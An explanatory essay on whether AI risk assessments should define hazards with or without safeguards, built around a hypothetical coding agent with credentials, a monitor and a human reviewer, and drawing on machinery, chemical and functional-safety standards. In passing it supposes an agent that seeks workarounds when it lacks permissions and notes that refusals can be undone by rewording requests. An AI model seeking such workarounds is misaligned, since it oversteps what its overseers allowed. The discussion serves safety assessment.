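# How AI risk assessments define hazard relative to assumed safeguards and oversight

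## What hazard, risk and safeguard mean, and what an assessment assumes

A risk assessment is an organised attempt to work out what could go wrong with a product or system, how likely and how bad that would be, and whether the result is acceptable. Companies that build advanced AI models carry out such assessments, and regulators have begun to ask for them. An assessment usually starts from a list of hazards, the things that could cause harm. For an AI system, whoever draws up the list must decide whether to describe the system with nothing restraining it or as it will run, with filters, monitors and human reviewers. The same model can look alarming when described without these safeguards and ordinary when described with them. People who use the word "hazard" differently can therefore disagree about a system even when they agree on all the facts.

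### From hazard to harm

The usual reference point for the vocabulary is ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), better known as Guide 51, in which two international standards bodies give definitions for anyone drafting a safety standard. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, describe it as the root of many product-safety standards. Its central terms are short:

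- Harm is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment.
- A hazard is a "potential source of harm".
- A hazardous situation is a circumstance in which people, property or the environment face one or more hazards.
- A hazardous event is an event that can cause harm.
- Risk is the combination of how probable a harm is and how severe it would be.

The terms form a chain, which Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, take from a related machinery standard: hazard, then hazardous situation, then harm. One of their example commands tells a household robot to bring hot coffee to someone's daughter. The hot coffee is the hazard. Once the robot carries it within the girl's reach there is a hazardous situation, a spill would be the hazardous event, and a burn would be the harm. They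 write the middle link as

$$hs(\eta, p, s) \triangleq \mathrm{Exposed}(p, \eta, s)$$

where $\eta$ is the hazard, $p$ a person and $s$ the state of the system at that moment. The state $s$ appears in the definition of the hazardous situation and is absent from the definition of the hazard. A lid on the cup makes a burn less likely, but the coffee underneath is as hot as before. Letting the coffee go cold removes the hazard itself.

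Unlike hazard, risk is defined in a way that already includes safeguards. ISO/IEC make the probability of harm depend on exposure to the hazard, whether a hazardous event occurs, and the possibilities of avoiding or limiting the harm. The lid affects whether the event occurs, and a parent standing nearby affects the chance of avoiding the burn. So every risk estimate assumes something about safeguards, even if only that there are none.

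The guide also uses the term "residual risk" for the risk that remains after protective measures are in place. It has no term for the risk before those measures, which other standards call "inherent", "initial" or "unmitigated" risk. The protective measures in the guide range from redesign to training and supervision, and they can either eliminate hazards or reduce risks. Under the guide, designers should try safe design first, then guards and protective devices, then information for users. The guide's reason is that experience shows even well-designed guards can fail or people can defeat them. This order makes sense only if the hazard still exists once a guard is in place.

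The definition of hazard has the same wording in the guide's first edition, also from ISO/IEC, and in the 1999 edition, which the electrotechnical vocabulary reproduces in Electropedia's *hazard* (2013). Usage is looser. Under a note to the vocabulary entry, people can name a hazard after its origin or the harm they expect, as in "electric shock hazard" and "drowning hazard". Confusion is easier still in French, which uses *risque* for both hazard and risk (IEC, 2013). ERA's *Hazard*, a glossary entry from the EU's railway agency, gives the definition from ISO 45001, the workplace safety standard, whose note also counts hazardous situations and circumstances of exposure as hazards. On that wording, the coffee within the girl's reach is itself a hazard, and hazards are no longer distinct from hazardous situations.

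Some descriptions of hazards also bring safeguards back in. ISO/IEC Guide 51 notes in its introduction that hazards can vary with the user, the environment and "the integrity of control mechanisms", though an introductory remark probably should not outweigh the definition. Obi and colleagues, who study robots, give a clearer example. Their list of actions whose side effects create hazards includes removing a safety barrier, and that hazard is hard to describe without mentioning the barrier.

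### The wording in the International AI Safety Report

The best-known glossary written for AI differs from the guide on another point. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Mindermann, Privitera and colleagues (2025) define a hazard as "any event or activity that has the potential to cause harm", and give loss of life, injury, social disruption and environmental damage as examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) keeps this definition but lists only loss of life and injury. The shorter list probably changes little, since the words "such as" before the examples leave it open. But by including social disruption, the 2025 list extended harm beyond the guide's health, property and environment, and this extension is no longer explicit in the 2026 edition.

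The larger difference is that Guide 51 defines a hazard as a source of harm, while the AI glossary's definition is closer to the guide's separate term for an event that can cause harm. Suppose a model could help someone make a biological weapon, but nobody has ever asked it to. The unused skill is a hazard under the guide's definition but not under a strict reading of the glossary's, because nothing has happened and nobody is doing anything. That reading may put too much weight on a line meant for policymakers, but it is supported by the same glossaries' separate entry for "risk factors", conditions that make harm more likely or worse. The 2025 example is weak guardrails and the 2026 example is poor cybersecurity, so a missing safeguard raises the risk without itself being classed as a hazard.

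Researchers who model AI risks in detail have mostly returned to defining hazards as sources of harm. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) applies the guide's definition to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The hazard is a model with CBRN capabilities, the event is the release of an agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. Chin concedes "some subjectivity" in separating hazards from other sources of risk, and chooses capabilities because they are dual-use, since the same biological knowledge also serves medical research. Touzet and colleagues are more cautious. They treat capability scores, which do not themselves measure the amount or likelihood of harm, as proxies for hazard and as inputs to a risk model. That model must also account for who would attack, what they would attack and by what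 route.

### What restrains a system, and what it can do

An example makes the remaining terms easier to follow. A coding agent is an AI system that does software work by running commands, reading the results and trying again. Suppose a company has one work on its own servers and gives it credentials, the keys and passwords it needs to log in. The agent can reach those servers over the internal network but cannot reach the internet. A monitor, another AI model, reads the agent's commands as they run and raises an alert when one looks wrong. An engineer reads every proposed change to the company's code before it goes live.

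A safeguard is any measure meant to prevent, detect or limit harm, such as training the agent's model to refuse requests for ransomware. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines the term a little more narrowly, as a measure intended to prevent harm, which, read strictly, might exclude an alarm that only goes off afterwards. Deployment controls are safeguards on how people release or use a system, such as cutting the agent off from the internet. Oversight is the ability of people, or of systems acting for them, to observe what an AI system does and to correct or stop it. The engineer has oversight as long as she can see a bad change and reject it. Monitoring is only the observing part, so if the monitor flags a command when nobody is on call, the company has monitoring but, for the moment, no oversight.

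Some safeguards are easier to separate from the model than others. Bengio and colleagues place monitoring at the level of the system and note that it leaves the model unchanged. An assessor can therefore switch the monitor off and test the same model. Trained refusals are part of the model, so an assessor who wants to test it without them has to find or make another version.

Capability is what a system can do when it or its user tries. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) draws on a similar philosophical account, in which a system can do something just when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". The agent's model has a capability for intrusion if it usually gets into a test server when told to break in. Propensity is what a system tends to do. An agent that looks for a workaround whenever it lacks a permission has a worrying propensity, even if it rarely finds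 one. An affordance is a tool, permission or opportunity that a deployment gives a system, such as the agent's credentials.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models distinguishes between capabilities, propensities and affordances. According to a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, providers must consider all three as sources of risk. *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a summary by the law firm BCLP, gives offensive cyber skill as an example of a capability and lawlessness as an example of a propensity. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a framework for governing AI agents, draws the distinction differently. It classes an agent's components and design as affordances but treats executing code and altering the agent's permissions as capabilities. Capabilities in this sense include some of what the deployment supplies,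 so two assessors who both report "capabilities" may have measured different things.

### The question in notation

Let $R(m, d, S)$ be the risk of model $m$ in deployment $d$ with safeguards $S$. For the coding agent, $m$ is the underlying model, $d$ is the job together with the credentials and the servers they open, and $S$ is the set {isolation, monitor, review}. To credit a safeguard is to lower the risk estimate because one assumes the safeguard works. Residual risk keeps the whole set:

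$$R_{\text{residual}} = R(m, d, S)$$

Inherent risk leaves out some subset $L$ of the safeguards, possibly all of them:

$$R_{\text{inherent}} = R(m, d, S \setminus L), \qquad L \subseteq S$$

The choice of $L$ fixes the baseline, the set of safeguards that the assessment treats as present or absent. It matters more than it looks. Take some invented figures, holding severity fixed and leaving isolation as it is. Suppose that with neither monitor nor review there is a 10% chance in a year that the agent wrecks a server, and that the monitor and the reviewer would each miss one such attempt in five, independently of each other. Either of them alone brings the figure down to 2%, and the two together bring it to 0.4%. The monitor is then worth 8 percentage points to an assessor who leaves review out and 1.6 points to one who counts it. Neither has made a mistake, but a bare statement that "the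 monitor reduces the risk" hides a fivefold difference. (Independence is a generous assumption here; anything that fools both would leave the combined figure well above 0.4%.)

Sorting things into $m$, $d$ and $S$ also takes judgement. Isolation could go into $d$, as a fact about where the agent runs, but then an assessor who removes every safeguard still leaves the agent without internet access. A workable rule is to put something in $S$ if somebody installed it to prevent, detect or limit harm, and in $d$ if it is there for the agent's work. An assessment can hardly leave $d$ out. Even signatories of the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), who provide models rather than finished systems, recognise that assessment should cover the foreseeable system architecture, the surrounding software and the computing power available when the model runs.

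It is agreed that risk depends on the safeguards $S$, but there is disagreement about whether a hazard can be specified without mentioning them. If it can, two companies that use the same model for the same job should list the same hazards, and differences in their safeguards should change only their risk estimates. Otherwise, the company with better safeguards may accurately list fewer hazards.

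### One agent, four hazard entries

Suppose the company with the coding agent keeps a risk register, which lists each risk with its owner and a plan. Four colleagues each draft the hazard entry for the agent.

One person writes, "The model is skilled at breaking into computer systems." This entry describes $m$. Whoever is responsible for it will test the skill, and may pick a weaker model or try to have the skill removed, though Bengio and colleagues warn that current techniques for removing a capability often only suppress it, so it can be recovered. AI developers base their capability thresholds, the levels of skill at which they commit to further assessment or stronger safeguards, on entries of this kind. Because the entry doesn't mention the credentials, the company can't tell much from it about how worried to be about this particular job.

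Another colleague writes, "The model could use its credentials to take over the servers. Severity high, with no credit for isolation, monitoring or review." This entry includes $d$ and mentions $S$ only to exclude it from the rating. The owner must decide how strong the safeguards need to be and require evidence for each one before crediting it. An easier option is to limit the credentials to the servers the agent needs, which lowers the rating before any safeguard is considered.

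A third draft reads: "The agent holds access that nobody is watching." This resembles what the safety engineer Nancy Leveson means by a hazard, a state of the whole system, and it doesn't mention the model's skill. The work that follows mostly concerns infrastructure and staffing. The company can make the credentials expire whenever the monitor stops reporting, and check that alerts reach someone on a Sunday. It should also examine how carefully people oversee the agent, because Bengio and colleagues report that humans overseeing automated decisions tend to trust the system more than intended. If an engineer approves changes without reading them, part of the agent's work goes unwatched, even though the review appears on every chart.

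The last colleague asked people, and her line has two halves: "For us, an outage or stolen source code. For our customers, a machine they were never told about that can read their records." No test of the model would have revealed the second half, and a loss of privacy doesn't fit easily into a definition of harm based on health, property and the environment. Acting on the second half means telling the customers, giving them some say in what counts as serious, and perhaps moving their records to servers the agent cannot reach.

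Two ordinary events show how the drafts differ. In the first, the monitor crashes for six hours overnight while the agent keeps working normally. The engineer sees only proposed code changes, so nobody sees the commands the agent runs during those hours. In the second, the company replaces the model with one that is better at intrusion and changes nothing else.

| Hazard entry | Depends on | The monitor crashes for six hours | A more skilled model replaces the old one |
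|---|---|---|---|
| Skill at intrusion | $m$ | No change | The hazard grows |
| That skill, with no safeguards credited | $m$, $d$ | No change, since the monitor never counted | The rating rises |
| Access that nobody is watching | $d$, $S$ | The hazard appears, then ends | No change |
| What the company and outsiders each regard as dangerous | $m$, $d$, $S$ and who is judging | The company may log a fault where customers see an exposure | Depends on what customers learn and how they take it |

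If its register held only the skill entry, the company would have no reason to investigate the crash. If it held only the unwatched-access entry, the company could install the stronger model without reopening the assessment. A register can hold all four entries, but their owners would close them at different times. The skill entry stays open for as long as the company uses a model that can break into servers. The entry that credits no safeguards stays open until the company changes the model or trims the credentials, however good the monitor gets. The owner of the unwatched-access entry can close it once the credentials reliably lapse whenever the watching stops. The company can't close the entry about customers on its own.

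## The view that a hazard exists before any safeguard

The entry that describes the coding agent's model as skilled at breaking into computer systems follows an old engineering practice. Engineers first list what could hurt someone as if there were no safeguards, and only then choose the safeguards. On this view the skill is a hazard whether or not anyone watches the agent, much as a saw blade is sharp with or without its guard. The best argument for this view is practical, since a company that lists its hazards this way can see which ones it could remove entirely.

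### The order of work in machine design

ISO 12100 is the general standard for designing safe machines. Its 2010 edition, which Standards Malaysia's *Safety of machinery* (2012) adopts without technical change, gives designers five tasks in a fixed order:

1. Set the limits of the machine, including what it is for and how people can be expected to misuse it.
2. Identify the hazards, and the situations that expose someone to them.
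3. Estimate the risk in each case.
4. Decide whether that risk needs to come down.
5. Remove the hazard, or reduce its risk with protective measures.

The last task follows the same order as in Guide 51: redesign, then guards, then warnings. A flowchart in the standard places the question "Can the hazard be removed?" before these three steps. Suppose two moving parts of a press come close enough together to crush a hand. The designer can widen the gap until a hand fits safely, or narrow it until no hand can get in. Either change removes the crushing hazard, so no guard is needed for it. According to a note in the standard, designers can eliminate a hazard only at the redesign stage.

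If the designer had described the press with its guard already fitted, "crushing" would not be listed as a hazard, because the guard keeps hands out, and nobody would have a reason to look at the gap. Designers can consider removing a hazard only if they have listed it separately from its guard. Under the standard, they therefore assume that a hazard will sooner or later lead to harm if nobody takes protective measures.

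Designers also have to consider that workers must suspend a guard's protection for some jobs and may be tempted to defeat a guard that slows production. A hazard list that assumed the guard was in place would be wrong whenever a worker removed it.

A draft revision, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), extends this reasoning to software. Under the draft, a cybersecurity breach "does not introduce new hazards", though it can set off hazardous events. An intruder who starts the press remotely exploits a crushing hazard that already existed. Likewise, the crash of the coding agent's monitor did not change the skill entry. The draft never came into force. CEN-CENELEC's *Revision of EN ISO 12100 ‘Safety of Machinery’ Reaches Critical Stage* reports a negative vote on it, and the catalogue entry in DIN's *Safety of machinery* (2026) lists a newer draft, open for public comment until 14 September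 2026.

The 2010 edition doesn't hold to the view perfectly. Its notes allow for hazards that "appear unexpectedly", such as crushing after an unexpected start-up, which a fault in the control system can cause. This is awkward for the view, because a press at rest can't crush anyone and the failed control sets it moving. Designers must also check whether a new protective measure brings hazards of its own, and add those to the list. A powered guard door, for instance, can trap fingers. This is less of a problem for the view, because the door is another moving part with its own hazard.

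### Chemicals, bacon and cigarettes

In 1974 tens of tonnes of hot cyclohexane escaped from a plant at Flixborough in England, and the explosion killed 28 people. Trevor Kletz, a British chemical engineer who was then a safety adviser at the chemical company ICI, responded in a 1978 article called *What You Don't Have, Can't Leak*. He argued that the industry kept adding protective equipment to plants when it could often keep less of the dangerous material in them. In what he later called inherently safer design, engineers remove or reduce the hazard itself by using less of a dangerous substance, replacing it with a safer one, or storing it in a milder state, such as cooler or diluted.

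The Bhopal disaster of 1984 is probably the strongest case for Kletz's approach. Methyl isocyanate leaked from a pesticide plant in India and killed thousands of people. The plant had a refrigeration unit, a scrubber and a flare tower, but none contained the leak. Kletz pointed out that the chemical was an intermediate, which the company found convenient to store but did not need to. An assessor who assumed the three safeguards would work could have overlooked the option of not storing it.

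The owners of the Flixborough plant could have held less cyclohexane, but they needed some because it was the raw material. The coding agent's company can similarly choose a model with less skill at intrusion, but it is doubtful how much this would help, because finding weaknesses in software is part of fixing them.

Cancer researchers separate hazard from risk even more strictly. The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, classifies agents by the strength of the evidence that they can cause cancer, not by how much cancer they cause. In October 2015, IARC put processed meat in Group 1, "carcinogenic to humans", which already included tobacco smoking. Its accompanying Q&A sheet said that eating 50 grams of processed meat each day raises the risk of colorectal cancer by about 18%. It also cited estimates of about 34,000 cancer deaths a year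 worldwide from diets high in processed meat, compared with about a million from tobacco. The gap in individual risk is wider than those totals suggest, since the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention puts a smoker's risk of lung cancer at 15 to 30 times a non-smoker's.

Such a list has the advantage of staying valid when people's exposure changes. If everyone gave up smoking tomorrow, tobacco would still belong in Group 1, and anyone considering starting again would still have a warning. But the list doesn't rank its entries, and some newspapers treated bacon as if it were as dangerous as cigarettes. A developer that publishes an unranked list of dangerous skills can expect the same misreading. IARC also doesn't completely separate hazard from exposure. Group 1 includes working as a painter, and what a painter breathes in depends partly on ventilation and masks.

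### Inherent hazards in AI

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, carried the idea into AI safety. They define an inherent hazard as one "inherently or characteristically posed by a system", and their example is the hazardous material in a chemical plant. A systemic hazard, by contrast, comes from the surrounding organisation or society, for instance from a poor safety culture. They break risk down with what they call a notional equation:

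$$\text{Risk} = \text{Hazard} \times \text{Exposure} \times \text{Vulnerability}$$

Hendrycks and Mazeika express risk as hazard × exposure × vulnerability, where "hazard" stands for the hazard's severity and prevalence, and the multiplication signs mean only that the factors interact. The owner of a chemical plant can use less dangerous chemicals (hazard), build far from towns (exposure) or give workers protective clothing (vulnerability). Hendrycks and Mazeika then match areas of AI research to the factors. Alignment research reduces hazards inherent in the model, such as dishonesty or power-seeking. Robustness, the ability to withstand attacks and unusual situations, reduces vulnerability. Monitoring reduces exposure, so it can lower the risk while leaving the hazard unchanged.

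Most of these inherent hazards are propensities, but Chin, in modelling weapons risks, chose capabilities. If the company trains its coding agent to stop looking for workarounds when it lacks a permission, the hazard shrinks on Hendrycks and Mazeika's account but stays the same on Chin's, because the agent can break into servers as well as before.

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) disputes this use of alignment in safety analysis. Khlaaf treats alignment with human values as a system requirement, a statement of what the system should do, and argues that safety analysis has to include the harm a system causes while meeting its requirements. For example, an agent that follows an instruction to clear old files may still delete the only backup.

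Hendrycks and Mazeika's own examples also fit poorly with the idea of an inherent hazard. They count driving more slowly as reducing the hazard of a car crash, but speed depends on the driver as well as the car.

### Fragile glasses and vulnerable towns

A potential source of harm is what philosophers call a disposition, a property that shows itself only under certain conditions. A glass is fragile even if it never breaks. On the simplest account, being fragile means that it would break if struck. This account causes some trouble for the view that hazards come before safeguards, because it makes the trigger part of the hazard's description. For example, calling a model skilled at intrusion means that it would break into an ordinary target if someone told it to and gave it some tools.

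A property defined by a trigger can still be independent of its surroundings. Philosophers call a property intrinsic if perfect duplicates always share it. Two identical glasses are equally fragile even if one sits in a padded box. If all dispositions were like fragility, an assessor could describe any hazard completely by describing only the thing that has it.

Jennifer McKitrick argues in *The metaphysics of dispositions* that some dispositions depend on a thing's surroundings. Vulnerability seems to be a disposition, since something can be susceptible to harm without being harmed at the moment. But if two towns are identical and an army is camped outside one to defend it, the undefended town is more vulnerable. A door key is a more everyday example. If the lock is changed, the key can no longer open the door, although the key itself is the same.

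The coding agent has some dispositions that are intrinsic and others that depend on its surroundings. Suppose a second company runs an exact copy of the model and gives it no credentials. Both copies are skilled at intrusion, but only the first can log in to the servers and take them over. The skill is therefore intrinsic, while power over the servers depends on the surroundings. If hazards include dispositions of the second kind, a description of them has to mention the surroundings, which include isolation as much as credentials. An assessor can still leave isolation out because somebody installed it for safety, but that reason reflects the assessor's purposes rather than a fact about where the hazard ends.

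McKitrick's argument shows that some dispositions depend on surroundings, but not that hazards do. A defender of the view can use "hazard" only for the agent's skill and count its credentials as exposure, as Hendrycks and Mazeika's equation allows. This is consistent, but the resulting entry includes little about the agent's actual job.

David Lewis's *Finkish Dispositions* suggests another way to divide up a hazard. Following the philosopher C. B. Martin, Lewis notes that two things can have paired dispositions that jointly produce one response. A break-in is a good example, since it takes both a skilled model and a server with a flaw. The company could list both, and would then notice that patching the server is also a way to remove the hazard.

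### Removing a disposition and masking it

Toughening a glass removes its fragility. Packing it in foam only masks the fragility, because the glass would break just as easily once unpacked. The order of work in ISO 12100 is based on the same distinction. Widening the gap in a press removes its disposition to crush hands, while adding a guard only masks that disposition.

Some dispositions disappear in just the circumstances that would normally reveal them, which matters for testing. Philosophers call these dispositions "finkish". *Powers opposed and intrinsic finks* retells Lewis's story of a sorcerer who protects a fragile glass and will alter it the moment anything strikes it. The glass on the shelf is fragile, but it wouldn't break if struck because the sorcerer's change would remove its fragility.

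Suppose the company connects its monitor to the login system, so that the agent loses its credentials at the first suspicious command. A tester tells the agent to take over the servers, the agent loses its credentials, and the attack fails. The agent still had the power to take over the servers until it tried to, and it would keep that power through any attempt the monitor missed. Testing with the safeguards on is a good way to find out whether harm would follow, but a poor way to find out what the agent could do without them. The view that a hazard exists before any safeguard is most convincing here.

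Trained refusals are harder to classify because they are part of the model. *Unfinkable dispositions* proposes testing what a thing would do under ideal conditions, with no outside interference, whether masking or finkish. For the coding agent, that means switching off isolation, monitoring and review, then telling the model to break in. If it refuses, it isn't disposed to break in on request. But the same model might comply after a little further training, or if someone reworded the request.

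Philosophers dispute whether a thing's own properties can mask its dispositions. In *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, Handfield and Bird discuss people who follow rules imperfectly. They deny that such people have a straightforward disposition to follow the rule, merely masked by other dispositions, because some of the interference is intrinsic to the person and relatively permanent. Handfield and Bird do not discuss AI, but if their argument is applied to it, much depends on how long a model's refusal lasts. The company has some right to say that it changed the model if the refusal survives determined efforts to undo it. A refusal that a user can undo in an afternoon is closer to foam packing around a glass, which protects the glass without making it less fragile.

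| What the company does | Skill at intrusion | Power over these servers |
|---|---|---|
| Picks a less skilled model | Reduced or removed | Reduced |
| Trains the model to refuse | Masked or removed, depending on how lasting the refusal is | The same |
| Issues narrower credentials | Unchanged | Reduced |
| Has credentials lapse at the first suspicious command | Unchanged | Present until the agent tries to use it |

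### When nobody can say what the product is for

Engineers can object to the view on practical grounds. Under ISO 12100, the designer sets the machine's limits before identifying its hazards. By then the designer knows what the machine is for, what materials will go through it and who will be near it, including visiting children. Under the text that Standards Malaysia adopted, a band saw that cuts meat needs separate treatment from one that cuts wood. The designer may list hazards before choosing guards, but only after establishing how the machine will be used. A general-purpose AI model has no settled use on which to base such a list.

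The method that Obi and colleagues use for household robots shows how much knowing the task helps in identifying hazards. A language model first looks for hazards inherent in the commanded action "regardless of context", and then for hazards added by the room and the person being served. Throwing a knife at someone, for example, is unacceptable in any room. The robot's command provides a starting point by naming an action and an object, which assessors lack when a model has not yet been given a task.

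Misuse is a further difficulty. In machine safety, foreseeable misuse means things like carelessness and shortcuts. ISO's 2025 draft excludes illegal misuse from the assessment, except for cyber threats that affect safety. That is reasonable for a saw, whose maker can do little to stop someone using it as a weapon. But with general-purpose AI, help with weapons or break-ins is among the main worries, and an assessor who applied the draft's rule unchanged would have to leave out much of that help. The draft covers AI inside machines and lists its "unintended self-evolving behaviour" among possible malfunctions, but such machines still have a known purpose.

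Khlaaf takes the objection seriously, and calls risk assessment of general-purpose models "intractable" as things stand because they have so many applications. She proposes a separate risk assessment for each intended use of an AI model. The idea comes from driverless cars, whose developers write an operational design domain, a description of the conditions in which the system is designed to work properly. A car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe in a city or a storm. Similarly, aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design and have no procedure for certifying vehicles in general.

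To define the domain, assessors work through five categories: the application, the users and other people involved, the part of the system through which harm could come, protected characteristics such as race, and the assets at stake. They then look for hazards in combinations of these. Khlaaf's sample lists have 17 applications and eight kinds of people, which makes 136 combinations before the other three categories are added. Fixing the application reduces that to eight. In one of her worked entries, a skin cancer classifier may miss cancers on non-white skin because its training data underrepresents some groups. Assessors give each hazard an index for severity and frequency, and recalculate it once mitigations are in place. The hazard remains listed, as the older view requires. Khlaaf leaves open how to estimate frequency, and nobody yet knows how to do this well for AI systems.

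This answers the objection well for the coding agent, because the company can write down that the agent maintains certain code on certain servers and work out what could go wrong there. However, Khlaaf's categories include human reviewers and monitoring, so the company should be careful not to build oversight into its description of the domain before listing any hazards.

The answer is much weaker for the developer that supplies the model. A band saw's limits are mostly physical, since it can't do much except saw. But a model that a company uses for maintenance can still write an attack on somebody else's servers unless filters or access rules prevent it. Deployment controls therefore partly define the domain, and an assessor who lists only the hazards inside it has assumed those controls work without saying so. Khlaaf does want assessors to consider how a system might escape its limits,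 but to do that they need to know what the model can do outside them. This requires the general assessment that the method was supposed to avoid.

Khlaaf could reply that a developer with no defined use for a model shouldn't claim to have assessed its safety. That may be right, but developers release general-purpose models anyway, and somebody has to decide which skills to test first. The view that hazards come before safeguards can still guide that work if each entry states its trigger. For the coding agent's model, such an entry might read: "Told to break into an unpatched server, with a command line and nobody interfering, it usually succeeds." The phrase "nobody interfering" refers to safeguards, but only to specify that none are in place.

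## The view that hazards should be rated with stated safeguards left out

One entry in the coding agent's risk register rates a takeover of the servers "with no credit for isolation, monitoring or review". The person who wrote it may think all three safeguards work well, but left them out because the company will use the rating to decide how good they need to be. If the rating already included the monitor's effect, the risk would look small and would seem to justify a cheaper monitor.

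People who design protection for chemical plants and oil platforms similarly estimate a risk with some of the protection left out, compare it with the level they can tolerate, and require that protection to reduce the risk by the difference. Unlike a list of hazards, the estimate accounts for the job, the surroundings and how often things go wrong. Most of the difficulty is in deciding which protection to leave out.

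### Equipment under control

IEC 61508 is the main international standard for functional safety, the part of safety that depends on devices detecting danger and responding, as when a sensor triggers a valve to close. Engineers begin with the "equipment under control" (EUC), which might be a tank, a train or a car. Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, a Norwegian university course text, stresses that this equipment does not include the safety systems, because engineers add those only after assessing the hazards. The "EUC risk" is the risk from the equipment and its ordinary controls. According to a note to the definition, quoted by Fowler (2022) in *IEC 61508 Viewpoint on System Safety in the Transport Sector*, its main purpose is to give a reference point that leaves out the safety systems.

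Dividing that risk by the tolerable level gives the reduction that the protection must supply:

$$\text{required reduction} = \frac{R_{\text{EUC}}}{R_{\text{tolerable}}}$$

In one of Lundteigen's examples, the pressure in a tank would exceed its design limit once every five years without protection, and the owner can tolerate that once in 10,000 years. The protection must therefore cut the frequency by a factor of 2,000. A single device could do this if it failed at most 1 time in 2,000, and so could two independent devices if one failed 1 time in 100 and the other 1 time in 20. Engineers grade electronic protective devices by safety integrity level. For devices that seldom have to act, level 1 covers failure rates between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100, and each further level, up to level 4, is ten times stricter.

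Fowler, a safety consultant, thinks that parts of the rail and air traffic industries pay too little attention to the starting risk and too much to how often safety systems fail. He writes the reduction that a safety function actually achieves as

$$\delta R_{\text{act}} = \delta R_{\text{max}} - \delta R_{l} - \delta R_{c}$$

where $\delta R_{\text{max}}$ is what it would achieve if it never failed, $\delta R_{l}$ is what is lost when it fails to act, and $\delta R_{c}$ is the new risk it creates by acting wrongly. The coding agent's monitor would add to $\delta R_{c}$ if it halted a harmless database repair halfway through. A company could measure all three terms and still not know whether the remaining risk is tolerable, because that depends on how large the risk was to begin with.

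### Initial risk in MIL-STD-882E

The US military's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, has a similar idea called initial risk, which is the first assessment of a hazard and stays on record as a fixed baseline. Engineers give each hazard a severity from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (negligible) and a probability from A (frequent) to E (improbable), with F for a hazard they have eliminated. Together these set the risk level, which is High, Serious, Medium or Low. A catastrophic but remote hazard (1D) and a marginal but probable one (3B) are both Serious. Engineers separately record the level they plan to reach through safeguards and the level that applies to a particular test or operation. More senior officials must accept the higher risks, and may have to do so again if the risk rises.

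A fixed baseline helps a programme keep track of how bad a hazard looked before anyone worked on it. But the definition sets the baseline at the first assessment and doesn't list which safeguards to leave out. If the first drawings already include an interlock that cuts the power when someone opens a door, the initial risk may already account for the interlock. Two programmes could then record different initial risks for the same hazard just because one started its assessment later.

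Because probabilities are hard to estimate for software, engineers using the standard combine severity with how much control the software has. Software that can cause an accident before anything could intervene goes in the top control category. It goes one category lower if an independent safeguard would have time to intervene. Oversight therefore affects from the start how much scrutiny the software gets.

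### Counting layers of protection

Chemical companies developed layer of protection analysis (LOPA) in the 1990s, and most of the process industry now uses some form of it. Engineers take one cause and one consequence at a time. They estimate how often the cause occurs, multiply by the chance that each protective layer fails, and compare the result with a target. Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), in *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA*, expect the result to be right only to an order of magnitude. Bridges and Dowell helped originate the method.

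Suppose a valve on a tank sticks once in ten years, and the pressure rises. An operator who hears the alarm fails to respond 1 time in 10, and a relief valve fails to open 1 time in 100. If the two are independent, the tank bursts with a frequency of

$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.01 = 0.0001 \text{ per year}$$

or once in 10,000 years. Britain's Health and Safety Laboratory (2016) calls this result the "mitigated event frequency". If the company's target is 0.000005 a year, or once in 200,000 years, it needs another layer whose chance of failure is at most

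$$\frac{0.000005}{0.0001} = 0.05$$

which is 1 time in 20. A device at integrity level 1 can manage that. The requirement changes with the layers that the engineers credit:

| Layers credited | Frequency per year | A new layer may fail at most | Integrity level |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 1 time in 20,000 | 4 |
| Operator only | 0.01 | 1 time in 2,000 | 3 |
| Relief valve only | 0.001 | 1 time in 200 | 2 |
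| Operator and relief valve | 0.0001 | 1 time in 20 | 1 |

The tank is the same in every row, but engineers who credit no safeguards would have to ask for a level 4 device, which some industries refuse to consider because they doubt that anyone can build and run one. LOPA exists partly because of such unnecessary demands. Bridges and colleagues recall that some early standards would have required a minimum integrity level for a given consequence, with little regard for the protection a plant already had. Some of LOPA's originators needed a way to argue that their systems were safe enough.

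The opposite danger is that a company credits layers it doesn't really have. Bridges and colleagues therefore allow credit only for a layer whose failure figure the plant can defend with its own records. They give the example of a relief valve. Studies by several companies put the chance that the valve itself fails between 0.001 and 0.02. But a relief valve often has isolation valves on either side, and the chance that somebody had left one of these closed was 0.01 to 0.04, even when it was tagged to stay open. The committee behind a 2015 guidebook decided that such a relief valve should count as failing 1 time in 10 until the site proves otherwise. In the example above, that raises the frequency to 0.001 a year, so the new layer must fail no more than 1 time in 200. A company that forgot the isolation valves would have a level 1 device where it needed level 2.

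Bridges and colleagues are just as strict about people, counting a human response as a layer only if the company has tested it. They report that most companies have no programme for testing how staff respond to critical alarms. To support a 1 in 5 failure rate for the coding agent's reviewer, the company could slip some bad changes into her queue and count how many she misses. Multiplying failure rates also requires the layers to be independent, and Bridges and colleagues say that engineers must use other methods when they are not.

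Forgetting the baseline leads to two mistakes in the arithmetic. The first is to consider each cause of an accident separately. *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach* (Chambers, 2020) contrasts analysing one cause with analysing several. Suppose a pump fault also threatens the tank once in ten years, and the same two layers guard against it. Taken alone, each fault still requires a new layer that fails 1 time in 20. Together, the faults give an accident frequency of 0.0002 a year, so the new layer can fail at most 1 time in 40.

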